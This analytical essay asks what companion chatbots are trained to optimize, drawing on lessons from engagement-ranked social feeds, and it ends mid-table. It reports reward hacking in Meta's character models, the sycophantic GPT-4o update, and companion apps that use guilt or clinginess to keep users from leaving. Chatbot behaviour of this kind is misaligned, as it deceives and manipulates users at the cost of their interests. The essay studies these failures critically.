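# What a companion chatbot should optimize: lessons from recommender systems that moved beyond engagement

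## Companion chatbots, social feeds and how a signal becomes an objective

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that people use for company, emotional support or role-play. Some products, such as Character.AI, are sold for this purpose. A general assistant such as ChatGPT also counts when someone uses it this way, which may well be more common. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey by the centre, which is based at Elon University. It found that 27% of US adult internet users had used a language model for at least one social or emotional purpose in the previous six months. Of that group, 83% had used ChatGPT for any purpose, and 8% had used Character.AI. The 27% is a broad measure because it includes anyone who had used AI for amusement. A fifth of the group, or about 5% of adult internet users, said they used it when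 feeling lonely. Use looks more common among younger people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, of whom 33% had used AI as a companion.

Developers of a companion chatbot have to decide what to train it towards. Social media companies faced a similar decision with recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders the items a person sees. Most large platforms chose engagement, meaning what a user does with an item, such as clicking, liking, watching or answering. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent is keeping the conversation going. In the Elon survey, 27% of companion users said their chatbot at times wants to keep them talking, and 35% said it at times agrees with them too much. These impressions don't show how the chatbots were trained. Platforms have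 spent years testing alternatives to engagement on very large numbers of people, and whether those results carry over to chatbots depends on how alike the two kinds of system are.

### How a feed ranks posts

A feed begins with a pool of candidate posts. For each candidate, models predict how likely this particular viewer is to react in each of several ways. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and shows the posts with the highest totals. X, formerly Twitter, published the code behind its For You feed in January 2026, as PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagement, and documentation of the code on Mintlify gives the formula:

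score = Σ (weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ))

Here P(actionᵢ) is the predicted probability that the viewer takes action i, and weightᵢ is a number the company chooses. Likes and replies have positive weights, and blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones.

The predictions are based mostly on past engagement. In *Ranking by Engagement*, Cunningham (2023) writes that the two predictors that often matter most are how frequently the user has engaged with similar content and how frequently other users have engaged with the item. More complicated models help mainly when there is little of this data.

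A small example shows how much depends on the weights. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an undated blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of a later version of X's code, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and about −234 for a report. The probabilities below are invented.

| | Weight | Post A: a friend's dog | Post B: a political provocation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P(like) | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
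| P(reply) | 5 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| P(report) | −234 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
| Score | | 0.127 | 0.208 |

Post B ranks first, although the viewer is four times as likely to like post A. If the predicted chance of a report on B doubled to one in a thousand, B's score would drop to 0.091 and A would rank first. Changing a weight can also put A first. According to the blog post, X adds 15 to the reply weight for an original post when its author and the viewer follow each other. If the dog's owner and the viewer follow each other, A's score rises to 0.277 and A ranks first, even though the posts and the viewer's likely reactions are the same.

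The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of past actions, so they don't mean that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that only a large coefficient lets them affect the ranking at all.

By the same account, X's code also adjusts the sum. A second post from one author keeps 62.5% of its score, and posts from accounts the viewer does not follow keep 75%. The system narrows a few thousand candidates to 50 and shows 35 of them. Other platforms work similarly. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical core as a linear combination of engagement predictions, often with hundreds of further terms and adjustments around it.

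### How a chatbot learns from feedback

A chatbot starts as a language model, which developers train to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This training makes it fluent but doesn't give it an aim in a conversation. Much of its aim comes later, when developers train it on feedback.

They first collect judgments about replies. Often a person reads two replies to the same conversation and picks the better one. They can also use logs of ordinary conversations, which show whether the user gave a thumbs-up or simply wrote back.

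Next they train a reward model, a second model that takes a conversation and a candidate reply and returns a single number. With comparison data, they fit it so that the gap between two scores predicts which reply the person chose:

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies. If the scores are equal, the person is equally likely to prefer either reply. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring reply, and a gap of 2 means 88%. If the data are logged labels instead, such as whether the user wrote back, the model predicts the probability of that event, just as it would predict a click.

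Developers then have two main ways to use the scores. In best-of-n selection the chatbot drafts n replies, the reward model scores them all and the user receives the winner. The chatbot itself stays as it was. In reinforcement learning the chatbot writes replies to a great many conversations, and an algorithm adjusts its internal parameters so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for straying from the model they started with:

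objective = average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The number β sets how heavily straying is penalized. The penalty exists because a reward model only approximates what people want. If the chatbot can stray far enough, training tends to produce replies that score well without delivering what the reward was meant to stand for, which is called reward hacking.

### Selecting posts and writing replies

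Best-of-n selection works much like a small feed, in that it predicts a score for each candidate reply and shows the one with the highest. Reinforcement learning resembles a feed less, because it changes what the chatbot itself tends to write, whereas a feed selects from posts that other people wrote.

If flattery scores slightly too high, a feed can promote only the flattering posts that people have already written, and best-of-n can deliver only the most flattering of n drafts. Reinforcement learning can push the chatbot beyond any of its earlier drafts, towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The supply of posts also changes, because creators adapt to whatever ranks well, as Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues point out in *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). But that adaptation depends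 on many people with their own reasons for posting, whereas training adjusts the chatbot's text directly to the score.

Errors are also harder to undo in a chatbot than in a feed. If an engineer raises a feed's reply weight from 5 to 20, they can change it back the next day and the feed will rank posts as it did before. But a tendency that a chatbot has acquired through reinforcement learning stays until someone retrains the model or returns to an older version.

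X's model scores each post independently of the other candidates. A reward model that judges single replies has a similar limitation, since it can score each of two hundred replies highly even though the conversation has lasted until four in the morning. The reply may also influence the person who rates it. All of this is inference from how the two kinds of system work. It suggests that a flaw that is tolerable in a feed might do more damage in a chatbot's reward, but it does not establish how much more.

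### Six kinds of signal

Any number a system raises is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what one wants. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes modern recommenders as based on the assumption that behaviour is a useful proxy for what people want, need or value. Other proxies are also available, and Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues give the fullest public account of those used on feeds.

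Their paper grew out of a one-day workshop. The organizers drafted 20 propositions beforehand, drawing on public information and personal experience. Eighteen participants then spent eight hours refining them and looking for consensus. They represented seven major content-ranking platforms, three universities and one institute, and former employees of an eighth platform also took part. The paper cites public evidence for each proposition where any exists, much of it from leaked Facebook documents. It gives outsiders a rare view of what practitioners believe, but some claims come from unnamed platforms with no published figures to support them, and those deserve less weight than the documented experiments.

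Cunningham and colleagues sort the signals into six types. The chatbot examples in the right-hand column are extrapolations from their definitions.

| Signal | Definition | On a feed | For a companion chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retention | Whether a user comes back, over days, weeks or months | Daily active users | Whether the user opens the app next week |
| Engagement | What a user does with an item or a reply | Click, like, comment, watch time | Another message, a longer session |
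| Quality score | A rating against a fixed standard, whoever is viewing | Spam or toxicity score | A rater's grade for accuracy |
| Item-level survey | A question about one post, video or reply | "Is this post worth your time?" | "Did this reply help?" |
| User-level survey | A question about overall experience, attitudes or well-being | Satisfaction with the platform | Loneliness over the past month |
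| User control | A setting that changes what the user gets in future | "See less like this", mute, block | "Stop flattering me" as a standing instruction |

Some of the boundaries are less clear than they look in the table. A like is engagement rather than a control because other people can see it and it does not directly set what the feed will show. Time spent looking at a post is also engagement, even though the user did nothing deliberate. Surveys represent a different group of users, because a platform shows them to a random sample, while a small share of users produces most of the clicks and complaints.

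Hardly anyone uses the controls on social feeds. Most platforms at the workshop put usage below 10%, apart from following accounts. Defaults also matter a great deal. An internal Meta document from 2021 recorded that 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to opt in, whereas 35% left them hidden when hiding was the default. Signals that users rarely give can still be worth predicting. Facebook trained a model on light negative feedback, such as clicking the X in the corner of a post, and used its predictions in ranking. Ratings of posts as "worth your time" rose by 3.3% against the control group, and the prevalence of viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%.

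Chatbots may have an advantage here, because users can state their preferences in ordinary words during a conversation. In the Elon survey, 28% of companion users had given their chatbot instructions about how to treat them. That is much higher than the platforms' numbers, though the figures are not directly comparable because the companion users had already adopted the technology.

### Four levels of objective

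Knowing which signal a company uses still leaves open where it uses it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels.

The top level is the company goal, an aggregate such as daily active users or revenue. The second is the holdout goal, which a team typically pursues over six to twelve months. The company keeps a random group of users off the team's new features and compares them with everyone else to measure what the team achieved. The third is the launch test, a shorter experiment, usually of one or two weeks, that helps the company decide whether to release a single change. The lowest level is the formula inside the algorithm, which includes predicted clicks and quality.

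"Optimizing for X" can mean any of the four, and people who argue about platforms often have different ones in mind. Arcamona and colleagues, several of whom worked on policy at Instagram, wrote that Instagram ranks content to create value for users, not to keep them on the app for as long as possible. They also listed past likes and direct messages among the important signals for ranking Stories. These statements can both be true, because the first is about the purpose of the ranking and the second is about its inputs. An interested party's description of its own purpose is weak evidence, but the use of engagement signals in the formula does not refute it.

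Cunningham argues that engagement is mostly a means to long-run retention. Executives care about retention and would give up a good deal of engagement to get it, while teams receive short-term engagement targets mainly because engagement is easier to measure. Pursuing engagement does seem to work, up to a point. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a semi-chronological feed in 2020, those users spent an average of 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months than users with the full production ranking. That ranking also included quality terms, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the loss of engagement prediction.

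Moving from the company goal down to the formula takes guesswork, because nobody can observe how much a single post contributes to a user's return. Cunningham sets out the problem with a simple model. Let r be a post's effect on retention, e its predicted engagement and q its predicted quality, all on standardized scales and jointly normal. The best estimate of r is then

E[r | e, q] = [(ρₑ − γρ_q) × e + (ρ_q − γρₑ) × q] / (1 − γ²)

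where ρₑ and ρ_q are the covariances of engagement and quality with retention, and γ is the covariance of engagement and quality with each other. Take made-up values of 0.3 for ρₑ and 0.2 for ρ_q. If engagement and quality are unrelated, the right weights are simply 0.3 and 0.2. If γ is −0.2, so that engaging posts tend to be somewhat worse, the weights rise to 0.35 and 0.27. Quality then deserves more weight than its own link with retention would suggest, because ranking by engagement alone keeps pulling in poor posts.

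The real values are hard to find. Estimating them by experiment takes many large, long-running tests, so platforms can try only a few combinations of weights. Estimates from ordinary usage data are more precise but have biases that are hard to remove. Cunningham and colleagues report that there is no consensus on the best method.

A chatbot company can use a signal in the same four ways. It can set a target for weekly users, keep a random group on an older model for six months, compare two model versions for two weeks before a release, or train a reward model on the signal directly. It could therefore say truthfully that none of its reward models predicts session length, and still release whichever version people talked to longest in each two-week test. Over enough releases, this would also favour longer conversations, though more slowly than rewarding session length directly.

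## What companion chatbots are rewarded for now

Chai Research rewarded a companion chatbot for engagement, the same objective a feed uses. Its app lets people talk to characters that play friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the system, which is now old. The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which Chai had fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue produced bland replies.

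### Chai's labels from user behaviour

Paying people to rank replies is slow and expensive, so Chai took its labels from the app's logs. It counted a reply as engaging if the user kept writing afterward, and as a failure if the user pressed the button to generate a new one. Chai also tried star ratings, which the app requested for 5% of replies.

A reward model learned to predict these labels from the last few hundred words of a conversation. Chai used it for best-of-n selection. Each time the user sent a message, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app sent the one with the highest score.

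Chai then ran A/B tests, in which randomly chosen groups of users get different versions of a product at the same time. A reward model trained on 12 million examples to predict whether the user would keep writing made conversations 51% longer on average. One that predicted whether the user would ask for a fresh reply made them 21% longer. Generating eight drafts instead of four added about 7% more but took twice as much computation.

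The paper's summary lists two gains from different tests, conversations up to 70% longer and retention more than 30% higher. To measure retention, Chai assigned new users to one of three reward models, or to none, and counted how many were still using the app 30 days later.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
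| The user does not ask for a fresh reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points either way, so the second and third rows may not differ, but the first looks lower. Cunningham's point that platforms pursue engagement mainly as a route to retention therefore needs qualifying for chatbots, because even a company that cared only about return visits could do better than to reward the next message. This evidence comes from one test on one app, with a model far weaker than today's.

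The star ratings were less useful. Users gave four stars, the maximum, to 84% of the replies they rated. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings barely changed the length of conversations, while one that predicted ratings of three or more stars lengthened them by 9.8%. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding bad replies matters more than finding top-rated ones. They also say the inherent goal of a social chatbot is to engage and entertain. They did not test whether users were better off for the longer conversations.

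### How Meta trains for engagement

Meta has since published a much fuller account of a much larger product. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The paper defines the goal as improving the breadth and depth of user engagement. The model started from Llama 3.1, Meta's general-purpose language model. Seven versions preceded the public launch in July 2024, and eight more followed by April 2025.

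For each version, Meta filters real conversations for privacy and safety, then samples from them, with no single character supplying more than 3% of the sample. Trained annotators read the character's description, the conversation so far and alternative replies, then rank the replies by how engaging they are. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and sometimes rewrite a poor reply.

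Meta trains a preference model on the rankings, with the comparison formula that chatbot developers generally use, and this model supplies the main reward. Meta also trains smaller classifiers on its logs to predict whether, after a given reply, the user will continue within ten minutes, send a heart, give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write a comment.

Meta then trains the chatbot itself. Several candidate models draft replies to real prompts, a reward model scores the drafts, and the chatbot learns to imitate those that score best. Next, Meta applies reinforcement learning based on the preference model's scores, holding the earlier conversation fixed and optimizing only the final reply. This takes less computation than simulating whole conversations, but the training doesn't directly measure where a conversation is heading.

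Finally, the new version faces a seven-day A/B test against the current one, typically with 10% of traffic on each. Meta reports two measures:

breadth = average over users of (periods in which the user engaged / periods in the test)

depth = total engagement / number of users who engaged at all

If the period is a day, someone who chats on two days out of seven contributes 2/7 to breadth. Total engagement can be the number of messages sent, for example. Depth counts only users who engaged, so a chatbot version that drove away light users could raise depth without anyone writing more. Reading breadth and depth together at least partly guards against this.

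The table gives the results for the eight versions after launch. A reward model's win rate is the share of prompts on which it scores the new version's reply higher than the old version's.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | −0.38% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
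| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

The largest gains, 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, came from different versions. Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight versions as improvements on both measures, although version 8 shows a small fall in breadth, well within the margin of error. Version 9 introduced images on request, and version 10 sent them unprompted. Nie and colleagues name the unprompted images as the main driver of engagement in version 10, so better conversation does not explain all of the gains.

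Still, training the characters with a reward based on annotators' judgments of which reply was more engaging made people use them more in most of these tests. This is strong evidence that companion chatbots, like feeds, can be optimized for engagement at scale.

### Version 12 and the trouble with a thumbs-up

Version 12 is the exception, because it had the highest win rate on user traffic of any version, yet its users engaged less deeply than those on the previous version. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Reinforcement learning had pushed the chatbot towards kinds of replies that the reward model scored unreliably, so the scores rose without the increase in engagement they were supposed to predict.

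Meta responded with a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 followed this rule, but their figures show a win rate of 68.1% for version 14, which also had the best breadth of any version. The cap is rough because it was based on one failure. The gap between the two win rates seems to be a better warning sign, since it was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version after launch.

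Meta could detect this instance of reward hacking because its A/B test directly measured what the reward was meant to approximate. The same test would pass a version that people used more even if it left them worse off. *CharacterFlywheel* describes the product as centred on entertainment, social connection and well-being, but none of its measures tracks users' well-being. The closest is the share of the chatbot's replies with positive sentiment, which doesn't measure the user's mood. Meta also counts a less preachy tone as an improvement. Most users would probably agree, but this measure could penalize a reply that suggests ending a long session.

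Meta's verdict on user signals is more surprising, given its goal. After trying the classifiers, it judged them unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues found four biases:

- People often skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and give it to the final answer. A classifier trained on their clicks therefore favours long answers over questions.
- People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. The classifier learns to score flattering goodbyes highly.
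- The balance of positive and negative reactions differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. The classifier can predict reactions by recognizing the use, without judging the reply.
- The classifier leans too heavily on how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the conversation.

All four biases arise because a click reflects the point the conversation has reached as well as the user's opinion of the reply. Recommender systems have similar biases, but a chatbot, unlike a feed, can create the moment that influences the click, simply by saying goodbye.

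*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes another live test, of a chatbot trained partly on the predicted chance that a user would leave a "love" reaction. The test randomly assigned users to a baseline, moderately optimized or aggressively optimized version. Love reactions rose with the weight on the new reward, most of all in emotional uses such as role-play, relationship support and companionship. But the aggressive version also began to end conversations unnecessarily. Meta's finding about goodbyes would explain why, though this is an inference. If it is correct, "engagement" covers conflicting objectives, because rewarding a chatbot for affectionate reactions can shorten conversations, while rewarding it for keeping users talking lengthens them.

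Meta still uses predictions of whether a user will continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up to help rank the drafts that the chatbot learns to imitate. This is a weaker use of those signals than reinforcement learning.

Changing the reward so that it no longer favors an unwanted habit does not always remove the habit. In one experiment, Meta hid all emojis from the reward model so they could not affect the score. The chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps, because it copied the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

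### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into the thumbs-up problem with a general assistant, ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's brief first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The company promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction instead, but did not say how it would measure that satisfaction.

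OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) describes the training in more detail. OpenAI combines several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

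A reward can lose influence in this way even if its own weight stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary reward gives a candid reply 0.6 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs-up reward gives them 0.4 and 0.7. If the thumbs-up reward has a weight of 0.2, the candid reply totals 0.68 and the flattering one 0.64, so training favours the candid reply. At a weight of 0.5, the totals are 0.80 and 0.85, and training favours the flattering one.

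OpenAI's checks before launch did not stop the update. None of the tests it required for release measured sycophancy. Its other offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. Because user approval counted in both the reward and the launch test, the test was unlikely to expose a bias towards flattery in the reward. OpenAI has since promised to consider blocking a release over problems with personality and similar behaviour, even when A/B tests look good.

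### Return visits as a launch criterion

OpenAI's post lists usage patterns among the things its A/B tests measure, but doesn't specify which patterns. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, supplies some of the missing detail. It drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some speaking with the company's approval and others anonymously.

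By April 2025, they report, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure. OpenAI narrowed many candidates for the update to a handful and tested those on users. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in extravagant language.

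This account relies on anonymous sources and calls for some caution, but it is consistent with OpenAI's own. In both, user data favoured the model, people who had tried it objected, and OpenAI followed the data and launched it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that OpenAI's teams traced the fault to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked.

The sycophancy was hard to undo. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, called GG. Sam Altman, the chief executive, then wrote that the "last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding.

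OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success. The company says it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It announced reminders to take a break during long sessions. It also monitors how many people return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats their return as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful.

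OpenAI rejected one engagement measure but kept retention. For someone who uses ChatGPT to read lab results, a return visit is reasonable evidence that the last one helped. It is weaker evidence for a companion chatbot, since a person may come back every night because the conversations help or because those conversations have replaced time with other people.

Like the return-rate measure, commercial pressure gave OpenAI's teams a reason to prefer whichever version brought people back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer model wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message included a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. That is a company goal, and it does not show that OpenAI put return visits into a reward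 model. The memo and the August statement both date from 2025, so they are not evidence about the objectives behind later models.

### Inferring behaviour from real conversations

Outsiders who can't see what a company rewards its chatbot for can still study how the chatbot behaves. In *When Chatbots Accommodate* (June 2026), Chu, Wu and colleagues examined about 47,000 conversation turns to find out how three chatbots respond when people disclose distress, ask for personal help or express significant beliefs.

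The data came from two earlier studies. Users of Character.AI and Replika had donated transcripts of their conversations. After Chu and colleagues removed fictional role-play and very short exchanges, 98 Character.AI and 47 Replika conversations remained. Another 386 conversations came from a controlled study in which 110 people talked weekly for four weeks to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, which remembered earlier sessions and had minimal instructions. Because the people and settings also differed, differences between the three chatbots cannot be attributed to the products alone.

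Chu and colleagues sorted each user turn into one of five states, such as distress with an external cause, distress with an internal cause, or a request for help. They sorted each chatbot turn into one of seven responses, including advice, a follow-up question, emotional validation, agreement with a belief, and a category for pushback, boundaries and referrals. A language model did most of the labelling. It agreed with two researchers about as well as they agreed with each other. But it missed around two-thirds of the turns they had labelled as pushback, boundary-setting or referral, so the reported rates for that category are too low.

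They then applied inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds behaviour that earns it. The inverse method starts with observed behaviour and finds a reward that would explain it. The estimated policy has the form

π(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a))

where π(a | s) is the probability of response a when the user is in state s, and Q(s, a) is the long-run value of that response under the inferred reward. A response with a higher value is more likely.

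The full paper by Chu and colleagues states that transcripts cannot recover a training objective, because the behaviour reflects the base model, its instructions and its safety layers all at once. The inferred reward therefore can't be taken as the company's hidden objective, although another version of the abstract is less careful and has the subtitle "What AI Companions Optimize for in Vulnerable Conversations". On conversations held back for testing, the method predicted responses about as well overall as smoothed counts of how often each response followed each state. It did better in rare states, but most of the findings can be read as response rates.

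When users expressed distress from within, GPT-4.1's estimated probability of giving advice was 25 percentage points higher than Character.AI's and 30 points higher than Replika's. Character.AI had no dominant response. It was 11 points more likely than GPT-4.1 to offer validation and 17 points more likely to give a reply outside the six substantive categories. The transcripts covered 112 different characters, which may be enough to explain the spread. Replika mostly asked follow-up questions. When users asked for help, all three most often responded with practical support.

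A chatbot's behaviour is weak evidence of what it was trained for. Replika's follow-up questions, for example, can help someone think through their distress, but they also invite another message, which is what Chai's reward model learned to predict. A chatbot trained for either purpose might ask them.

Some responses also seemed to vary with the user. GPT-4.1 asked fewer questions of people with high scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness when they described distress with an external cause. Replika asked such users more questions when their distress had an internal cause. Many of these groups were small, and Chu and colleagues treat the comparisons as exploratory. Only five differences passed their strictest statistical test, and all five were related to the content of the conversation rather than the user's characteristics.

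The change over time is better supported, though only GPT-4.1 had the repeated sessions needed to measure it. GPT-4.1's probability of asking a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week when users expressed distress from within, and by 6 or 7 when the distress had an external cause. For distress from within, boundary-setting, referrals and pushback together rose by nearly 4 points a week, but substantive pushback made up only 8% of that rise. The mix of user disclosures did not change detectably over the four weeks, so it does not explain these changes.

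This result would be unexpected from a chatbot that simply tries to keep distressed people talking. The audit cannot establish the cause, though one possibility is the chatbot's growing memory of earlier sessions. Neither a thumbs-up on a single reply nor a comparison of two replies would reveal a change that takes four weeks to appear.

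## Why more use can leave a user worse off

Chai, Meta and OpenAI all treated some form of continued use as a sign that people were getting something from the chatbot. Economists call this revealed preference, which means taking what people choose as evidence of what they want. The inference is often sensible, but Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, used a mathematical model to show when it fails. They had feeds and video platforms in mind, so applying their model to chatbots is an inference.

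In their example, a guest at a party eats nearly all the potato chips in a bowl, and the host has to decide whether to refill it. The guest may love chips or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl away, and the host can't tell which from how much the guest has eaten.

### An impulsive self and a reflective one

The model divides the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue, weighing the rest of the session against other uses of the time. Kleinberg and colleagues count only the reflective self's gains and losses as the user's welfare. They also assume that the platform wants to maximize that welfare, so the problems they find don't depend on a profit motive.

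A simplified example with invented numbers shows the difficulty for a chatbot. Each turn in reply style A is worth 1.0 to the user, who then continues with probability 0.5. Each turn in style B is worth 0.1, and the user continues with probability 0.9. A turn in either style takes time the user values at 0.2. If the probability of continuing is c, the expected number of turns is 1/(1 − c).

| | Style A | Style B |
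| --- | --- | --- |
| Value per turn | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Time cost per turn | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance of continuing | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Expected turns | 2 | 10 |
| Net value of the conversation | 2 × (1.0 − 0.2) = +1.6 | 10 × (0.1 − 0.2) = −1.0 |

A developer who rewards conversation length will pick style B, although it leaves the user worse off than not opening the app. Meta's A/B test caught version 12 because engagement fell, but style B would easily pass such a test. B would be better for the user too if each of its turns were worth more than 0.36, but a developer can't tell from the number of turns whether they are.

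The full model adds two things. The reflective self eventually has enough, and a user who expects a visit to go badly can stay away. Let v be the value of an item while the reflective self is still interested, W the cost of the time it takes, and q the chance after each item that the interest lasts. Let p be the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. Then:

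expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that the reflective self wants. The second term covers the overrun, when the user gains nothing and loses time. If the net value would be negative, the user doesn't start a session, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose a chatbot starts with v = 1.0, W = 0.2 and q = 0.5, and its developer changes the replies to make it steadily harder for users to stop chatting, without making the replies better.

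| Moreishness (p) | Expected turns | Net value to the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0.8 |
| 0.889 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Making a chatbot more moreish, or harder to stop using, looks like steady progress to a developer who tracks conversation length, until users suddenly leave. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this departure to going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness varies, conversations are longest at the setting where the user gains nothing from them.

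They also prove more generally that if the content that maximizes engagement differs from the content that is best for the user, the engaging content must either be more moreish or hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item. An example of the latter is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would be enough. A companion that spreads one useful suggestion over twenty turns would be similar.

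Engagement is a fair proxy for how much users benefit when all items are roughly equal in value and none strongly tempts users to keep consuming. Some temptation can even be good for users, up to a point, if the content is also more valuable.

In this model, the reflective self decides whether to visit, so return visits provide information that session length does not. Chai's results are consistent with this, since the reward that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least. But the model assumes that users correctly judge what a visit will be worth and that their tastes stay fixed, and either assumption could fail for someone attached to a companion chatbot.

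Training may also pick up impulsive reactions before considered ones. Lerman argues that fast, emotional responses are easier to predict because they are more frequent and more consistent across people. Training can then tailor a chatbot's replies to them. Kleinberg and colleagues note that the party analogy fits less well once the host can engineer chips to maximize eating. They were describing platforms that choose from an enormous stock of content, but the description fits a chatbot trained by reinforcement learning at least as well.

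### What companion apps do when a user says goodbye

Usage logs rarely show what users want on reflection, but a goodbye is a fairly clear sign that a user wants to stop. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how companion apps respond to goodbyes. They first checked three sets of chatbot conversations and found goodbyes in 12% to 23% of them. Longer conversations were more likely to include one.

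The researchers then audited six apps by having GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and announce that it was leaving. They repeated this 200 times per app, and two of them coded the companions' replies.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
| --- | --- |
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

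Of 1,000 replies from the first five apps, 374 were manipulative. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others claimed that the companion would suffer, demanded an answer, hinted at something worth staying for or described physically holding the user back. The record of Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion can let users leave without manipulating them. The apps were real, but a language model wrote the users' messages, even though the paper's abstract refers to "real farewells".

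The audit can't show why the apps behaved this way. De Freitas and colleagues mention optimization, developers' instructions and side effects of fine-tuning as possible causes. Chai has published the most direct evidence of training for longer conversations, yet its app had the lowest rate of clingy goodbyes among the five. That counts against a simple link between rewarding engagement and this behavior, although the system Chai described in 2023 may differ from the one in the audit.

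To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a scripted goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, chosen at random. After that they could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

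| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
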